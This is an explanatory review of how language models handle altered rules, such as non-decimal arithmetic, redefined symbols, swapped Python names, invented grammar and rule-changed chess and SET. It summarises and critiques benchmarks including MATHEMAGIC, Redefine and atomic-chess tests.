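This is weaker evidence than it looks. There are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers, so GPT-4 can't have stored more than a small share of the answers. It could have stored smaller pieces, such as the sums of single digits. But a gap can also widen without any memorization, because errors accumulate faster in the base where a solver is less reliable. For example, a solver might get each column right 99% of the time in base 10 and 80% in base 9. It would then score about 98% and 64% on two-digit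 sums, a gap of 34 points, and about 96% and 41% on four-digit sums, a gap of 55 points.

GPT-4's base-9 scores fit this model well. Squaring its two-digit score predicts 14.9% for four digits, and it scored 14.6%. In base 16, the same calculation predicts 55%, but GPT-4 scored 9.1%. That was worse than in base 9 and about the same as in base 11, so the more common base 16 had lost its advantage over base 11 by four digits. Of the bases tested, only 11 and 16 need letters as digits, and the letters may have caused more trouble as the sums grew longer.

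The worked examples, which showed the column-by-column addition of two numbers in the stated base, give the clearest evidence of what GPT-4 could do. One example raised the base-8 score from 60.2% to 97.3%, and sixteen raised it to 99.9%, level with base 10. GPT-4 could evidently add two-digit numbers in base 8, and its earlier errors came largely from not applying a sound method. Seeing a method would not have helped if it had only been looking up stored answers.

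In the other bases, sixteen examples still left gaps of 11 to 13 points. In base 9, they removed about four-fifths of the original gap. Part of the remaining gaps may come from single-digit sums, such as 5 + 8 = 12 in base 11, which GPT-4 still had to supply. A single example lowered the score from 56.5% to 25.7% in base 11 and from 74.0% to 49.1% in base 16. Wu and colleagues suspect that the letter digits caused these drops. They also say that the benefit of further examples levels off. This fits base 9, where the last eight examples added 2.6 points, but in base 11 the last eight added 7.3 points, so more examples might have narrowed that gap further.

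### Base arithmetic since 2023

Later models have largely overtaken these scores. *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025) includes a side experiment on number problems in non-decimal bases. One version used the letters A to D as symbols, and the other used randomly chosen tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads). OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1-mini solved every problem in both versions. GPT-4o is not a reasoning model, so the problems did not require long deliberation. They differ from Wu and colleagues' sums, and a perfect score on them doesn't guarantee one on a thousand random additions. Still, it would be wrong to cite GPT-4's 38.6% as a current model's score in base 9.

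Smaller reasoning models still have trouble, especially with multiplication. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, published in October 2026, tested eight downloadable models with 1.5 to 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). The problems covered addition and multiplication in base 7 and base 10, with numbers of one to ten digits. Each combination of base, operation and number length had 50 problems, and each model attempted every problem 32 times.

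All eight models solved every base-10 addition at least once, but in base-7 multiplication, on average 40% of the problems were unsolved after 32 attempts. Failures could rise sharply with the length of the numbers. A 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its larger R1 model left 6% of three-digit base-7 multiplications unsolved, and 74% of four-digit ones. Long multiplication is laborious in any base, so the base doesn't account for all of these failures. But the quantities were smaller than those in base-10 problems of the same length, since a six-digit number in base 7 is always smaller than 117,649.

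Models can also appear much more capable when they are allowed 32 attempts. On three-digit base-7 additions, the smallest DeepSeek model was right 8% of the time on its first attempt, but it solved 98% of the problems at least once in 32 attempts. The model seems to have been able to find the right answer, but very unreliably, which matters to anyone who needs a single answer and cannot check it.

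Some of this unreliability comes from how the model begins its response. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* tested small DeepSeek models on questions such as 6 + 3 in base 7, where the answer is 12. By default, the models mostly didn't check their work. When the researchers forced the response to start with a word such as "Okay", the models wrote longer solutions that revisited earlier steps, and their performance improved by up to 60%.

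A stronger reasoning model can also get ordinary addition wrong when the question is presented misleadingly. *Semantic Deception* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 worked out that it had to add 34825 and 6071, but answered 9496 instead of 40896. The summary of its reasoning mentioned Paris, apparently in response to wording about the capital of France. The paper acknowledges that this is a single data point but also presents it as a demonstration that chain of thought cannot fix such errors, a conclusion that one wrong answer can't support.

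When a model can run code, its score on base arithmetic mostly measures whether it translated the question into code correctly. Python can convert a numeral from any base up to 36 with one built-in function, so the model only has to use Python to convert the numbers, add them and convert the total back. Translating the question is a useful skill, but the score should be reported separately from those of models working in text.

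### Nine ways to change a calculation

Changing the base doesn't change the meanings of + and × or the order of the digits 0 to 9. O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues (2025) change these too in *MATHEMAGIC*. They take short calculations, such as 15 + 4 = 19, from the worked solutions in GSM8K, a popular collection of school word problems. They chose a popular source because models are likely to have memorized its calculations, and a memorized answer will usually be wrong once the rule changes.

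Their program then applies one of nine transformations. The paper illustrates each with 123 + 10, which is normally 133.

| Transformation | What changes | New answer |
|---|---|---|
| Swap symbols | + means × | 1230 |
| Swap digits | 1 and 2 trade places in the question and the result | 133 |
| Reverse digits | Every number reads backwards, including the result | 223 |
| Rotate digits | Digits move one place to the right, and the last moves to the front | 331 |
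| Add a constant | The result increases by 5 | 138 |
| Negate | The result changes sign | −133 |
| Modular arithmetic | Only the remainder after division by 11 counts | 1 |
| Trigonometric substitution | cos 60°, which is 0.5, replaces the first number | 10.5 |
| Change base | The result appears in base 8 | 205 |

A random seed determines the calculation and the details of the rule, such as which digits to swap. The seed is the starting number for a computer's random choices, so reusing it recreates a test exactly, while a new seed produces items that no model can have seen. O'Brien and colleagues generated five test sets of 405 items each. For most models, the average score varied by about one to three points between sets, which is small compared with the differences between models.

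The swapped-digits rule takes three steps. Suppose 1 and 9 trade places and the question is 15 + 4. The first step replaces 15 with 95 and leaves 4 unchanged. The second adds them normally to get 99. The third replaces each 9 in the result with 1, which gives 11. A model makes a reversion error if it uses ordinary arithmetic and answers 19, and a novel error if it omits the last step and answers 99.

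The paper's own examples of this rule are less useful as tests. In the table, swapping 1 and 2 turns 123 + 10 into 213 + 20 = 233, and swapping back gives 133, the ordinary answer. A sample prompt with 1 and 7 swapped asks for 11 + 77, which becomes 77 + 11 = 88, also the ordinary answer, so neither is a conflict item. The same prompt gives the model 10 × 3 = 210 as an example. Swapping the digits does give 70 × 3 = 210, but swapping back should change the answer to 270. The prompt is only an illustration, so the mistake may not appear in the test itself.

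Four of the nine rules only add a step after the original calculation. A model can work out 123 + 10 = 133 as usual, then add a constant, change the sign, take a remainder or convert the result to base 8. These rules test whether the model follows the extra instruction, but not whether it can add in a base other than 10. An average over all nine rules therefore isn't comparable with a score on Wu and colleagues' sums, where the base affects the addition in every column.

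### Stating the rule or leaving it to be inferred

O'Brien and colleagues gave the models up to 512 solved examples of a transformation, either with a sentence stating the rule or without one. Only the prompts with the sentence test a stated rule. The others require the model to work out the rule for itself, which is a separate skill. These are the scores in percent, with the size of each Qwen2.5 model in billions of parameters:

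| Model | Stated rule, no examples | Stated rule, 512 examples | No stated rule, 512 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.7 | 96.4 | 87.2 |
| GPT-5-nano | 83.5 | 86.6 | 65.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.4 | 76.9 | 47.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 81.7 | 81.8 | 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 72.2 | 77.1 | 57.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 69.8 | 73.2 | 49.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.5 | 72.2 | 38.7 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 47.8 | 50.6 | 31.0 |
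| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 43.1 | 39.7 | 16.9 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 8.8 | 5.4 | 1.8 |

Every model except GPT-5 did better with one sentence stating the rule than with 512 examples and no stated rule. GPT-5 did slightly better with the examples alone, and better still with both. Larger Qwen models were consistently better at following a stated rule without examples, but not at inferring a rule from examples, where the 32-billion-parameter model beat the 72-billion-parameter model by 6.5 points.

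GPT-5, the much smaller GPT-5-nano and the largest Qwen model all scored between 81% and 84% when given the stated rule and no examples. Because these models are so different, their similar scores may be due to the same unclear instructions. For swapped digits, the prompt states the rule only as an exchange of two digits, and it often, but not always, adds that the exchange also applies to the result.

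The base-change rule is more ambiguous. It says that the numeral system was changed to base 8, which a reader could easily take to mean that the numbers in the question are also in base 8. On that reading 123 + 10 is 133, because no column reaches eight, but the answer key has 205. Every prompt also told the model to answer "using decimal numbers only", which could mean base 10. Either reasonable reading could lead a model to answer 133, and the scoring would count this as a reversion to ordinary arithmetic. Examples would clear up such misunderstandings, which may partly explain why GPT-5 gained 12.7 points when given examples.

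### Why the scores start near 20%

Most models scored between 17% and 20% when given neither a rule nor examples. They had no way of knowing the transformation, so they gave the ordinary answer, which was right for about a fifth of the items. For instance, swapping 2 and 8 does not affect 15 + 4 = 19, reversing digits does not affect 4 + 4 = 8, and a result of 6 is still 6 in base 8. GPT-5, GPT-4o-mini and the largest Qwen model all averaged 19.8%, and rewording the instructions did not change that figure.

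This run serves the same purpose as deleting the stated rule from a test, so 20% is the score for ignoring the rule. Only the half-billion-parameter Qwen model scored far below that, at 3.9%, and 64% of its answers had no readable result.

The two rules agree on a fifth of the items. Assuming the models answered all of those correctly, we can estimate their scores on the items where the rules conflict. GPT-5's 83.7% becomes (0.837 − 0.20) ÷ 0.80, or about 80%, and its 96.4% with examples becomes just over 95%. When the rule was not stated and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had to infer it, its 38.7% becomes about 23%. These estimates would be somewhat higher if the models missed some of the items on which the rules agree.

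Digit rotation has this problem in an extreme form. A one-digit number never changes when its digits rotate, and a two-digit number doesn't change when rotated by two places. With a rotation of one place, 15 + 4 becomes 51 + 4 = 55, but with a rotation of two places it is still 19. O'Brien and colleagues found that the 72-billion Qwen model started with a high score on rotation and stayed there however many examples it saw. The model was giving ordinary answers, which were correct for most items, and had not learned the rule.

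The model scored lower when the prompt stated the rotation rule. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it treated the new rule as changing every answer, and so altered answers that should have stayed the same. It may also have made mistakes rotating digits it would otherwise have left alone. Either way, a model that tried to follow the rule could score lower than one that ignored it. Rotation scores mean little unless the tester removes items for which the rotation rule and the usual rule give the same answer.

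### Which rules the models fell back from

O'Brien and colleagues counted the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model's reversion errors separately for each rule. When no rule was stated, the model reverted less often on most transformations as it saw more examples, but it made more novel errors. They interpret this as a shift from ignoring the new rule to trying to apply it and making mistakes. The model did well on adding a constant and changing the sign, which each need one extra step, but poorly on changing the base.

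Swapped digits and reversed digits still produced many reversions after 512 examples. O'Brien and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of overcoming learned patterns, which probably do contribute. But the prompts did not state the rule, and a model that can't infer it from the examples has no better guess than the ordinary answer. The examples may even mislead the model, because swapping two digits leaves many calculations unchanged, so a prompt can look like ordinary arithmetic with a few errors. Reversions after a stated rule would be stronger evidence that learned patterns had overridden an instruction.

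Extra training in mathematics didn't help models infer new rules. O'Brien and colleagues compared two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models, one for general use and one adapted to mathematics. With 8 examples and no stated rule, the general model scored 29.1% and the maths-tuned one 25.3%. With 64 examples, the general model rose to 34.7% while the maths-tuned one fell to 20.4%, about the score a model would get by using ordinary arithmetic. The 1.5-billion-parameter versions both stayed near 20%, so their scores are little evidence of the tuning's effect.

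O'Brien and colleagues conclude that specializing in mathematics damages more general reasoning, but their comparison supports a narrower claim. It covers one family of models, and at only one size did either version score clearly above the floor. The prompts also didn't state the rule, so the comparison doesn't show whether the maths-tuned model would follow a stated one.

### Training on altered arithmetic

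If models lack practice with unfamiliar rules, training might provide it. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the general 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, training it further on specialized examples. For each transformation, they used 2,500 prompts, each with eight solved calculations and no stated rule.

The first model, trained on all nine transformations, improved on most of the items it had trained on, by as much as 60.6 points for trigonometric substitution. Its improvements on new items were much smaller, and some scores fell, including those for swapped digits by 21.4 points and rotation by 14.3. Negation was the exception, with a gain of 55.1 points on new items. Negation always takes the same single step, flipping the sign. For most of the other rules, the model must also find a detail in the examples, such as which two digits have changed places or what constant to add.

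They then trained separate models on one transformation each. Most improved substantially on new items that used their own rule, with gains of more than 50 points for negation and trigonometric substitution. The models trained on base changes and rotation improved only modestly, and the one trained on swapped digits got worse at swapping digits. Training on one rule also lowered scores on the others.

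In the last experiment, the model was trained on eight transformations and tested on the ninth. If it had learned to look for new rules in general, its score on the unseen transformation should have improved. The score rose by only 0.4 points on modular arithmetic and fell by 25.5 points on swapped digits. It again improved on negation, by 31.3 points, so some of the training carried over to a very simple rule.

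All of this training was in inferring rules, so it doesn't show whether practice with stated rules would transfer better. The results also come from one fairly small model. Still, they suggest that developers could raise their scores by training on the benchmark's published transformations without improving anything else, because training on one rule at a time often raised the score on that rule while lowering the others. Generating new items from new random seeds therefore protects the test against memorized items, but not against practice on a published rule.

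## Redefined symbols, program names and grammar

A model can accept the rule to use base 9 and still get a sum wrong by miscalculating. Tests that redefine a symbol mostly avoid this problem. One test uses the instruction "Redefine π as 462" followed by a question about the first digit of π. The correct answer under the stated rule is 4, but a model that uses the usual value of π answers 3.

The prompt comes from Redefine, a set of 1,244 questions that Xudong Shen entered in the Inverse Scaling Prize. *Inverse scaling* is performance that falls as models get larger, and the contest offered money for tasks that show it. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports that the contest attracted 99 entries and awarded 11 prizes. Each Redefine question offers two answers, one for the new meaning and one for the old, so every question is a conflict item and guessing scores 50%.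 Testers count the answer to which the model gives the higher probability as its choice. Paid workers checked a sample of the questions and agreed with all the official answers.

### How Redefine scores change with size

McKenzie and colleagues tested models of various sizes from each of several series, including OpenAI's GPT-3, Meta's OPT, a set of Anthropic research models, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. Most of the models had only been pretrained. In every series, the largest model did worse on Redefine than the smallest. The smallest models all scored above chance, but in more than half of the series the largest scored at or below chance.

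Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, asked whether such declines continue in still larger models. They ran the 11 winning tasks on Google's PaLM, whose largest version took about five times as much computing power to train as any model in the contest. On six tasks, performance fell and then rose again as the models grew. Redefine was one of the four on which it kept falling. PaLM's Redefine scores, in percent, with model sizes in billions of parameters, were:

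| Prompt | 1 | 8 | 62 | 540 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 |
| One solved example, different for each question | 64.8 | 68.2 | 67.1 | 69.1 |
| One solved example, always the same | 69.3 | 65.2 | 64.6 | 65.3 |
| The same example with its reasoning written out | 47.8 | 62.5 | 64.8 | 71.4 |

A single solved example removed the decline and raised the largest model's score by 21 to 25 points, so that model must have been able to answer many of the questions it had got wrong. The fixed example is an instruction to view 998+109 as text, without computing anything, and give its first digit. The answer is 9, whereas the sum, 1107, begins with 1. The example shows the model that it should take such instructions literally, though it doesn't help with the value of π.

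The scores in the last row rise with model size, partly because writing out the reasoning made the smaller models worse, as Wei and colleagues point out. Those models were probably not capable enough to benefit from it. In that row, the models also had to write an answer that exactly matched the correct one, so they no longer had an even chance of guessing right. Even with all this help, the 540-billion-parameter model only equalled the smallest model's score on the bare question.

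Even without an example, the largest model chose the old meaning on only about 56% of the questions, slightly more often than if it had guessed. It may follow some redefinitions reliably and ignore others, or it may be unsure about most of them.

### Why a larger model might do worse

McKenzie and colleagues propose four causes of inverse scaling. They attribute inverse scaling on Redefine to a strong prior, and suggest that larger models give the prior more weight relative to the prompt. In Memo Trap, another task in this group, the model has to write a quote that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in the word "heavy". Larger models were more likely to finish it with "fonder".

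The other three causes don't require a model to prefer its stored knowledge over the prompt:

- **Imitation of errors.** Models learn to reproduce mistakes that are common in human writing, such as rejecting a valid logical argument.
- **An easier, similar task.** Asked what a beagle is *not* a type of, a model may recognize that a beagle is a dog and choose "dog". A smaller model that can't follow the question at all guesses, and so does better.
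- **Misleading examples.** If every bet in the prompt that was worth taking also happened to win, a capable model may learn to judge bets by their outcome.

Wei and colleagues use the second of these to explain the tasks on which performance recovers. In their account, small models guess, medium-sized models do the easier task, and large models can do the intended task. They suggest that the easier task in Redefine is using a symbol's ordinary meaning.

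That account doesn't fit the smallest PaLM model, which scored 71.5%, well above guessing. It may have been copying from the prompt. The prompt about π contains the number 462, so a model that tends to copy would favour 4 whether or not it understood the redefinition. If so, part of the decline with size comes from larger models copying less, and the small model's high score is poor evidence that it followed the rule. Running the questions without the redefinition would help check this.

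Tests on models of a fixed size provide better evidence that the prior strengthens. McKenzie and colleagues tested Anthropic's research models at 15 points during training. On Redefine, the small models improved as training went on, while the large ones improved and then got worse. A model's parameter count doesn't change during training, so something the large models learned late must have made them worse at the task. A stronger prior toward ordinary meanings is a natural explanation, though these results don't rule out others.

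### Swapped names in Python

A redefinition can also appear in program code. In Python, `len` gives the length of something and `print` displays it. The line `len, print = print, len` swaps the two names. After that, a programmer has to write `len(print(x))` to display the length of x. The usual `print(len(x))` would display x and then raise an error.

Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, built 1,000 test items of this kind from real code. They downloaded 559 popular projects from GitHub and extracted functions that had a written description and used at least two of Python's built-in functions. For each item, they picked two of those built-ins and placed a line swapping their names above the function. The model's two possible continuations were the original code, which the swap had made wrong, and the same code with the two names exchanged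 to match.

Every model gave the original code the higher probability every time, so accuracy was zero at all sizes. To see any effect of size, the researchers had to look at how strongly each model preferred the wrong continuation. They used the loss

loss = −ln [P(correct) / (P(correct) + P(original))],

averaged over the items. A model that considers the two continuations equally likely has a loss of 0.69. If it considers the original code ten times as likely, the loss is 2.40, and if a thousand times, 6.91.

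Loss rose with size in the models trained mainly on ordinary text. On a scale where 1 means a perfectly steady rise, the correlation between size and loss was 0.97 for GPT-3 and 0.94 for OPT. It was only 0.46 and 0.10 for the two CodeGen series, which Salesforce trained on code, and 0.01 for Google's FLAN-T5. The larger version of OpenAI's Codex, another code model, did better than the smaller one, but there were only two versions to compare, and most of the other series also had only a few sizes.

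The design may exaggerate the effect, because the wrong continuation is published code that some of the models may have seen in training, whereas the correct one is a new variation on it. Larger models memorize more of their training text, so a large model might prefer the original because it has memorized that function, not because it relies on the usual meaning of `len`. Testing with newly written functions would avoid this problem.

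The loss also doesn't show whether the swap line affected the model. Suppose a large model assigns the original code 10,000 times the probability of the swapped code without the line and 100 times with it, while a small model assigns it 10 times the probability in both cases. The large model has the higher loss, but only it responded to the redefinition.

Researchers can't always see a chat model's probabilities, so Miceli-Barone and colleagues showed chat models both programs and asked which was correct. Anthropic's two Claude models were right 10 to 18% of the time, and the larger one did better. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were right less than 4% of the time. Guessing would have been right about 50% of the time, so these models systematically chose the familiar code. In a few manual conversations, GPT-4 still failed after the researchers hinted at the solution.

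### A Python that counts from one

Python allows programmers to reassign names, so the swap line leaves the language's rules unchanged. To answer correctly, a model has to apply those rules using the names' new meanings. By contrast, ThonPy, the version of Python in which Wu and colleagues counted positions from one, changes a rule of the language.

Suppose a program sorts the list ["ab", "ba"] by x[1], the character at position 1 of each word. In Python, position 1 is the second character, which is b in "ab" and a in "ba", so the result is ["ba", "ab"]. In ThonPy, position 1 is the first character, so the result is ["ab", "ba"]. A model that answers ["ba", "ab"] for the ThonPy program has made a reversion error. Sorting ["aa", "bb"] would not be a conflict item, because the result is the same in both languages.

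Wu and colleagues asked models to work out what a ThonPy program would do or to write one, using short programming problems from the existing HumanEval set. Their comprehension check used the same kind of question with much simpler programs, such as one that picks an item from a list. GPT-4 did substantially worse in ThonPy than in Python.

ThonPy's rule is in plain English, so a model is less likely to overlook it than a single line of code. The rule is also less strange, because languages such as MATLAB and R count from one. However, the writing task may understate how much a model depends on Python. A program that goes through a list item by item, without mentioning positions, works the same way in both languages, so a model can solve some problems while ignoring the changed rule.

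### Constants, units and logic

*Pitfalls of Scale* (Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2025) extends the Redefine idea to 15 constants, including π, the speed of light and zero, and to common units of measurement. Some prompts give a constant a new value, which may be plausible (π is 4.5), far too large (500) or impossible (−10). Others replace one constant with another, such as π with the golden ratio. Prompts about units might redefine a minute as 100 seconds. The models answered in their own words or chose from a list.

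Stringli and colleagues found that larger models were more likely to answer with the memorized value. Changing the prompt style affected how often this happened but did not eliminate it. Larger models were also more likely to give a wrong answer when they could have declined.

Some of the questions make the results hard to interpret. "What is π multiplied by 3?" is a clear test, because the answer is 13.5 if π is redefined as 4.5 and about 9.42 otherwise. But one of the harder questions is "What is the Earth's surface area?" If π is redefined as 500, the formula 4πr² gives about 81 billion square kilometres, roughly 160 times the real figure. A model that gives the real figure may have failed to use the new value, or it may have correctly reasoned that calling a different number π doesn't change the Earth's size. Larger models are more likely to recall the Earth's area without calculating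 it, so questions like this could produce inverse scaling even if larger models were no worse at following definitions.

Exam questions and hardware manuals in digital logic often give a symbol a local meaning. In *When Models Ignore Definitions*, Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026) tested three newer systems, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on 30 short logic and circuit problems. In ordinary Boolean algebra, whose variables are either true (1) or false (0), AB means "A and B", A + B means "A or B", and A′ means "not A". One problem redefined AB to mean A + B and asked the models to simplify AB + A′B. Under the new definition, this becomes A + B + A′ + B, which always equals 1 because either A or A′ must be true. Both GPT and Gemini answered B, which is correct only under the usual definition.

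Claude got that problem right but got another wrong, which defined a NAND gate as one that outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. That is how an AND gate behaves, and a real NAND gate does the opposite. GPT accepted the new definition, while Claude rejected it and used the standard one. Claude's error may reflect judgment as much as a failure to understand. Someone who reads such a definition in a manual might reasonably suspect a misprint, and saying in the prompt that the change was deliberate would remove the doubt.

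Thota and colleagues' figures don't support their claims that reversion is persistent and that redefinitions were the hardest category for all three systems. The percentages imply that there were seven redefinition problems, of which Claude and GPT each missed one and Gemini missed two. GPT scored slightly lower on problems about ambiguous hardware, and Claude and Gemini each did as badly on problems with missing information as on redefinitions. With so few problems, the results show only that recent systems still revert sometimes, even on short problems, and that they don't all revert on the same ones.

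### Invented rules for English

In September 2026, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues presented evidence in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* that models can follow rules that run against the statistics of ordinary text. Critics use the term "stochastic parrot" for language models. The study tested the strong version of the claim, that models only reproduce surface patterns, such as which words tend to appear together. The researchers described invented variations on language to the models without showing them any examples of correct output. They ran each task 50 times per model, using GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama, and Qwen with its reasoning mode on and off.

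The first group of tasks used pairs of letters that are rare in English. One prompt asked for an ordinary story. A second listed the rare pairs but still asked for an ordinary story, and a third presented the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. A model that only repeats unusual material from its prompt should use the pairs about equally often in response to the second and third prompts. In the median GPT-4o story, rare pairs made up 0.2% of all letter pairs with the second prompt and 56.6% with the third. For OLMo, the figures were 0.6% and 70.7%.

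In the second group, models had to add an irrelevant verb, marked with the ending -qw, after each verb in a text. One version of the prompt also said that the added verb should be unrelated in meaning to the original verb. Verbs that occur close together in English usually have related meanings, so this instruction works against a strong habit. For every model, the paired verbs were less similar in meaning when the prompt included this instruction.

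The translation tasks were the hardest. In one, the past tense ending is -qw in the first invented language but -jx in the second, where -qw marks the future. Copying -qw into the second language would turn a past event into a future one. Another task required answers made of digits and punctuation that shared no characters with the prompt, so models could not copy from it. Scores run from 0 to 1, where 1 means that an answer has the same short character sequences as the answer key. Qwen in reasoning mode had the highest median, 0.65, followed by GPT-4o with 0.06. OLMo and Llama scored zero.

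Zimmerman and colleagues also checked whether the models could have seen the tasks before. They searched eight large collections of training text for 19 phrases from the prompts and answers, and found only one, in unrelated contexts. They then used statistics from those collections to predict what should follow 12 versions of the translation prompts. Only one version led to a prediction that appeared anywhere in the correct answer, and that prediction was in the wrong position.

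They infer from this that the models formed some abstract representation of the rules. Word statistics favoured other outputs, merely mentioning the rare letters did not produce the effect, and the best model preserved tense and family relationships while changing every symbol. They claim only that surface patterns can't explain everything the models did, not that the models understand language as people do.

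The evidence is uneven but good enough to reject the extreme view. In the story task, Llama, the only model not trained to follow instructions, used the rare letters about as often when the prompt only listed them as when it included an instruction to write with them. On the easier translation task, every model did better than random strings of characters, but a model could do that by copying fragments of the prompt. The study also doesn't measure a default-variant gap, because the invented tasks have no ordinary version of equal difficulty.

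Wu and colleagues' word-order task does make that comparison, by asking a model to find the main subject and main verb of English sentences whose words are in a different order. In ordinary English, the subject of "Anna helps Ben" is Anna. If the stated order is object, verb, subject, the subject is Ben. The verb is "helps" either way, so only the question about the subject tests the new rule. GPT-4 did worse with the altered orders than with normal English. To check that models understood the stated order, the researchers asked them to put simple reordered sentences back into normal order.

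This drop is compatible with the results from the invented languages, since Zimmerman and colleagues say that familiar patterns still constrained the models heavily. For example, writing a story entirely in rare letters was harder for most of the models than adding marked verbs to English, although the story had fewer rules.

### Whether size strengthens the prior

Larger models did worse within many of the older series. Anthropic's large research models also got worse late in training, which makes it more likely that the prior itself was growing stronger. Models can still overcome a stronger prior, since one solved example lifted the largest PaLM model from below chance to 69.1%. McKenzie and colleagues found that examples also improved Gopher's Redefine scores at every size, but the scores still fell as the models got larger.

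The type of question also affects whether accuracy rises or falls with model size. Finding the first digit of 462 is so easy that a larger model has almost no advantage, and a small model can score 50% by guessing, so any strengthening of the prior lowers accuracy. MATHEMAGIC's altered calculations are harder and have no answer options, so the smallest Qwen2.5 model scored near zero and larger ones were much better at following stated rules. Both results are possible if larger models have stronger priors and are also more capable.

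In these early tests, training models to follow instructions often made the problem worse. InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, preferred the wrong Python code more strongly than plain GPT-3 did. McKenzie and colleagues asked models to repeat a sentence without correcting its spelling mistakes, and some instruction-trained models showed a steeper decline in performance with size. They caution that their prompts did not use the dialogue format intended for Anthropic's instruction-trained models.

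The decline on Redefine was found in models developed in 2022 or earlier, most of which had no training in following instructions. The three systems that Thota and colleagues tested came several years later and got 17 of 21 answers right on redefinition problems. This result doesn't show that the effect of size has disappeared, because the systems come from different companies and the problems are not the same. A better test would give new redefinition questions to several sizes of one current model series, with and without the redefinition in the prompt.

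## Board and card games with altered rules

Games suit these tests because a computer can check any answer against the altered rules. In 2023, Wu and colleagues changed the rules of chess and the card game SET and asked models to judge what the new rules allowed. In 2026, two researchers asked models to choose moves in atomic chess, where captures cause explosions. Choosing a good move takes more skill than recognizing a legal one, so it is harder to tell whether a bad choice comes from relying on standard chess or from weak play.

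### Swapped pieces and mixed numbers

For the chess task, Wu and colleagues asked the models whether four-move openings were legal. In the altered version, the knights and bishops start on each other's squares, but every piece moves as usual. White can normally begin by moving a knight from g1 to f3. After the swap, that knight starts on f1 and can reach g3 but not f3.

The test used 400 openings, half legal only from the ordinary starting position and half only from the altered one. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%. Only a score well below that on the altered questions would suggest that the model is relying on the ordinary starting position.

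In SET, each card has a colour, a shape, a shading and a number of symbols, with three possible values for each. Three cards form a SET if each attribute is either the same on all three or different on all three. Wu and colleagues gave the models two cards and asked which card on the board would complete the SET. In the altered version, exactly two of the three cards had to have the same number of symbols.

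Suppose the two cards show one solid red oval and two solid red squiggles. The ordinary rule requires the third card to show three solid red diamonds, while the altered rule requires it to show one or two. No three cards can form a SET under both rules, so every question is a conflict item. The altered game may be slightly harder, because the solver has to treat number differently from the other three attributes.

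GPT-4 did substantially worse on the altered version of both games, with or without an instruction to think step by step. Wu and colleagues also made SET harder by showing the model only one card of the SET, or none, and having it find the rest. With no cards given, a 12-card board leaves 220 possible groups of three. GPT-4's scores on the ordinary and altered games rose and fell together as the difficulty changed, which suggests that it used some of the same search skill in both.

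The drop in the chess result may also partly reflect poor tracking of the pieces. The models saw a list of moves, not a board, so they had to work out where each piece was. In ordinary chess, a model can often make up for poor tracking by recognizing familiar openings, whose moves appear in thousands of game records. That shortcut fails when the pieces are swapped.

### How atomic chess changes a capture

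In atomic chess, a capture causes an explosion that destroys both the captured piece and the piece that took it. The explosion also destroys any other pieces on the eight surrounding squares, except pawns. The game ends immediately if a king explodes, according to the documentation for chessops, a programming library that supports chess variants.

Suppose White's queen is on d1 and an undefended black knight is on d5, with nothing between them and no other pieces near the knight. Players commonly value a knight at three points and a queen at nine. In standard chess, the queen takes the knight and White gains three points. In atomic chess, the capture also removes the queen, so White gains three points and loses nine.

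If the black king stands on e6, next to the knight, the better choice in each game is reversed. In standard chess, the king captures the queen, so White has given up a queen for a knight. In atomic chess, the explosion destroys the king and White wins. Defending a piece also stops working in atomic chess, because the explosion removes the capturing piece before it can be taken.

Both games use the same board, pieces and move notation, so a tester can give a model the same position twice and change only the rules. This is not possible with Wu and colleagues' swapped pieces, because a different starting position also leads to different sequences of moves.

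### Two hundred positions under two sets of rules

Co and Konuganti, in *Atomic Chess as a Counterfactual Benchmark for Quantifying Rule-Conditioned Generalization*, tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on 200 positions from the chess site Lichess, half from standard games and half from atomic games. In every position, the best move under standard rules was a severe blunder under atomic rules. Conflict items in arithmetic are chosen by the same logic, but chess moves can be bad to different degrees.

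They scored each move by how much it reduced the player's estimated chance of winning:

loss = (chance of winning after the best move) − (chance of winning after the chosen move).

If the best move gives a 70% chance of winning and the model's move gives 40%, the loss is 30 percentage points. These chances are estimated under the rules in force, so the same move can have a small loss under one set of rules and a large loss under the other. On average, the models lost 2.1 to 4.6 times as much under atomic rules as under standard rules in the same positions. The ratio does not show how large the losses were, since a rise from 2 points to 6 and a rise from 10 to 30 both give a ratio of 3.

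In another paper on the work, Co and Konuganti, in *Probing Policy-Level Memorization in Reasoning LLMs via Atomic Chess*, report three further comparisons:

- **More reasoning.** Higher reasoning effort reduced the gap but did not close it.
- **No stated rule.** When they removed the explanation of atomic chess, the models' performance collapsed.
- **Unfiltered positions.** Without the filter for positions where the two games conflict, the difference was hidden.

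They call the result "policy-level memorization". A policy is a way of choosing actions, so they suggest that a model can memorize which kinds of move suit which positions without memorizing any particular game. Tests that try to make a model reproduce its training text would not detect this kind of memorization.

Co and Konuganti presented this work in four workshop papers at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. The papers test the same two models and report the same range of ratios, so they are best treated as one body of evidence rather than four independent confirmations.

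### Whether the gap comes from the standard game

The selection of positions makes a gap likely, because a model that always played the best standard move would lose nothing in standard chess but blunder every time in atomic chess. These positions are useful for finding errors where a model reverts to standard rules, but the ratio doesn't measure how much worse the models play atomic chess in general. The comparison on unfiltered positions shows how much the selection matters.

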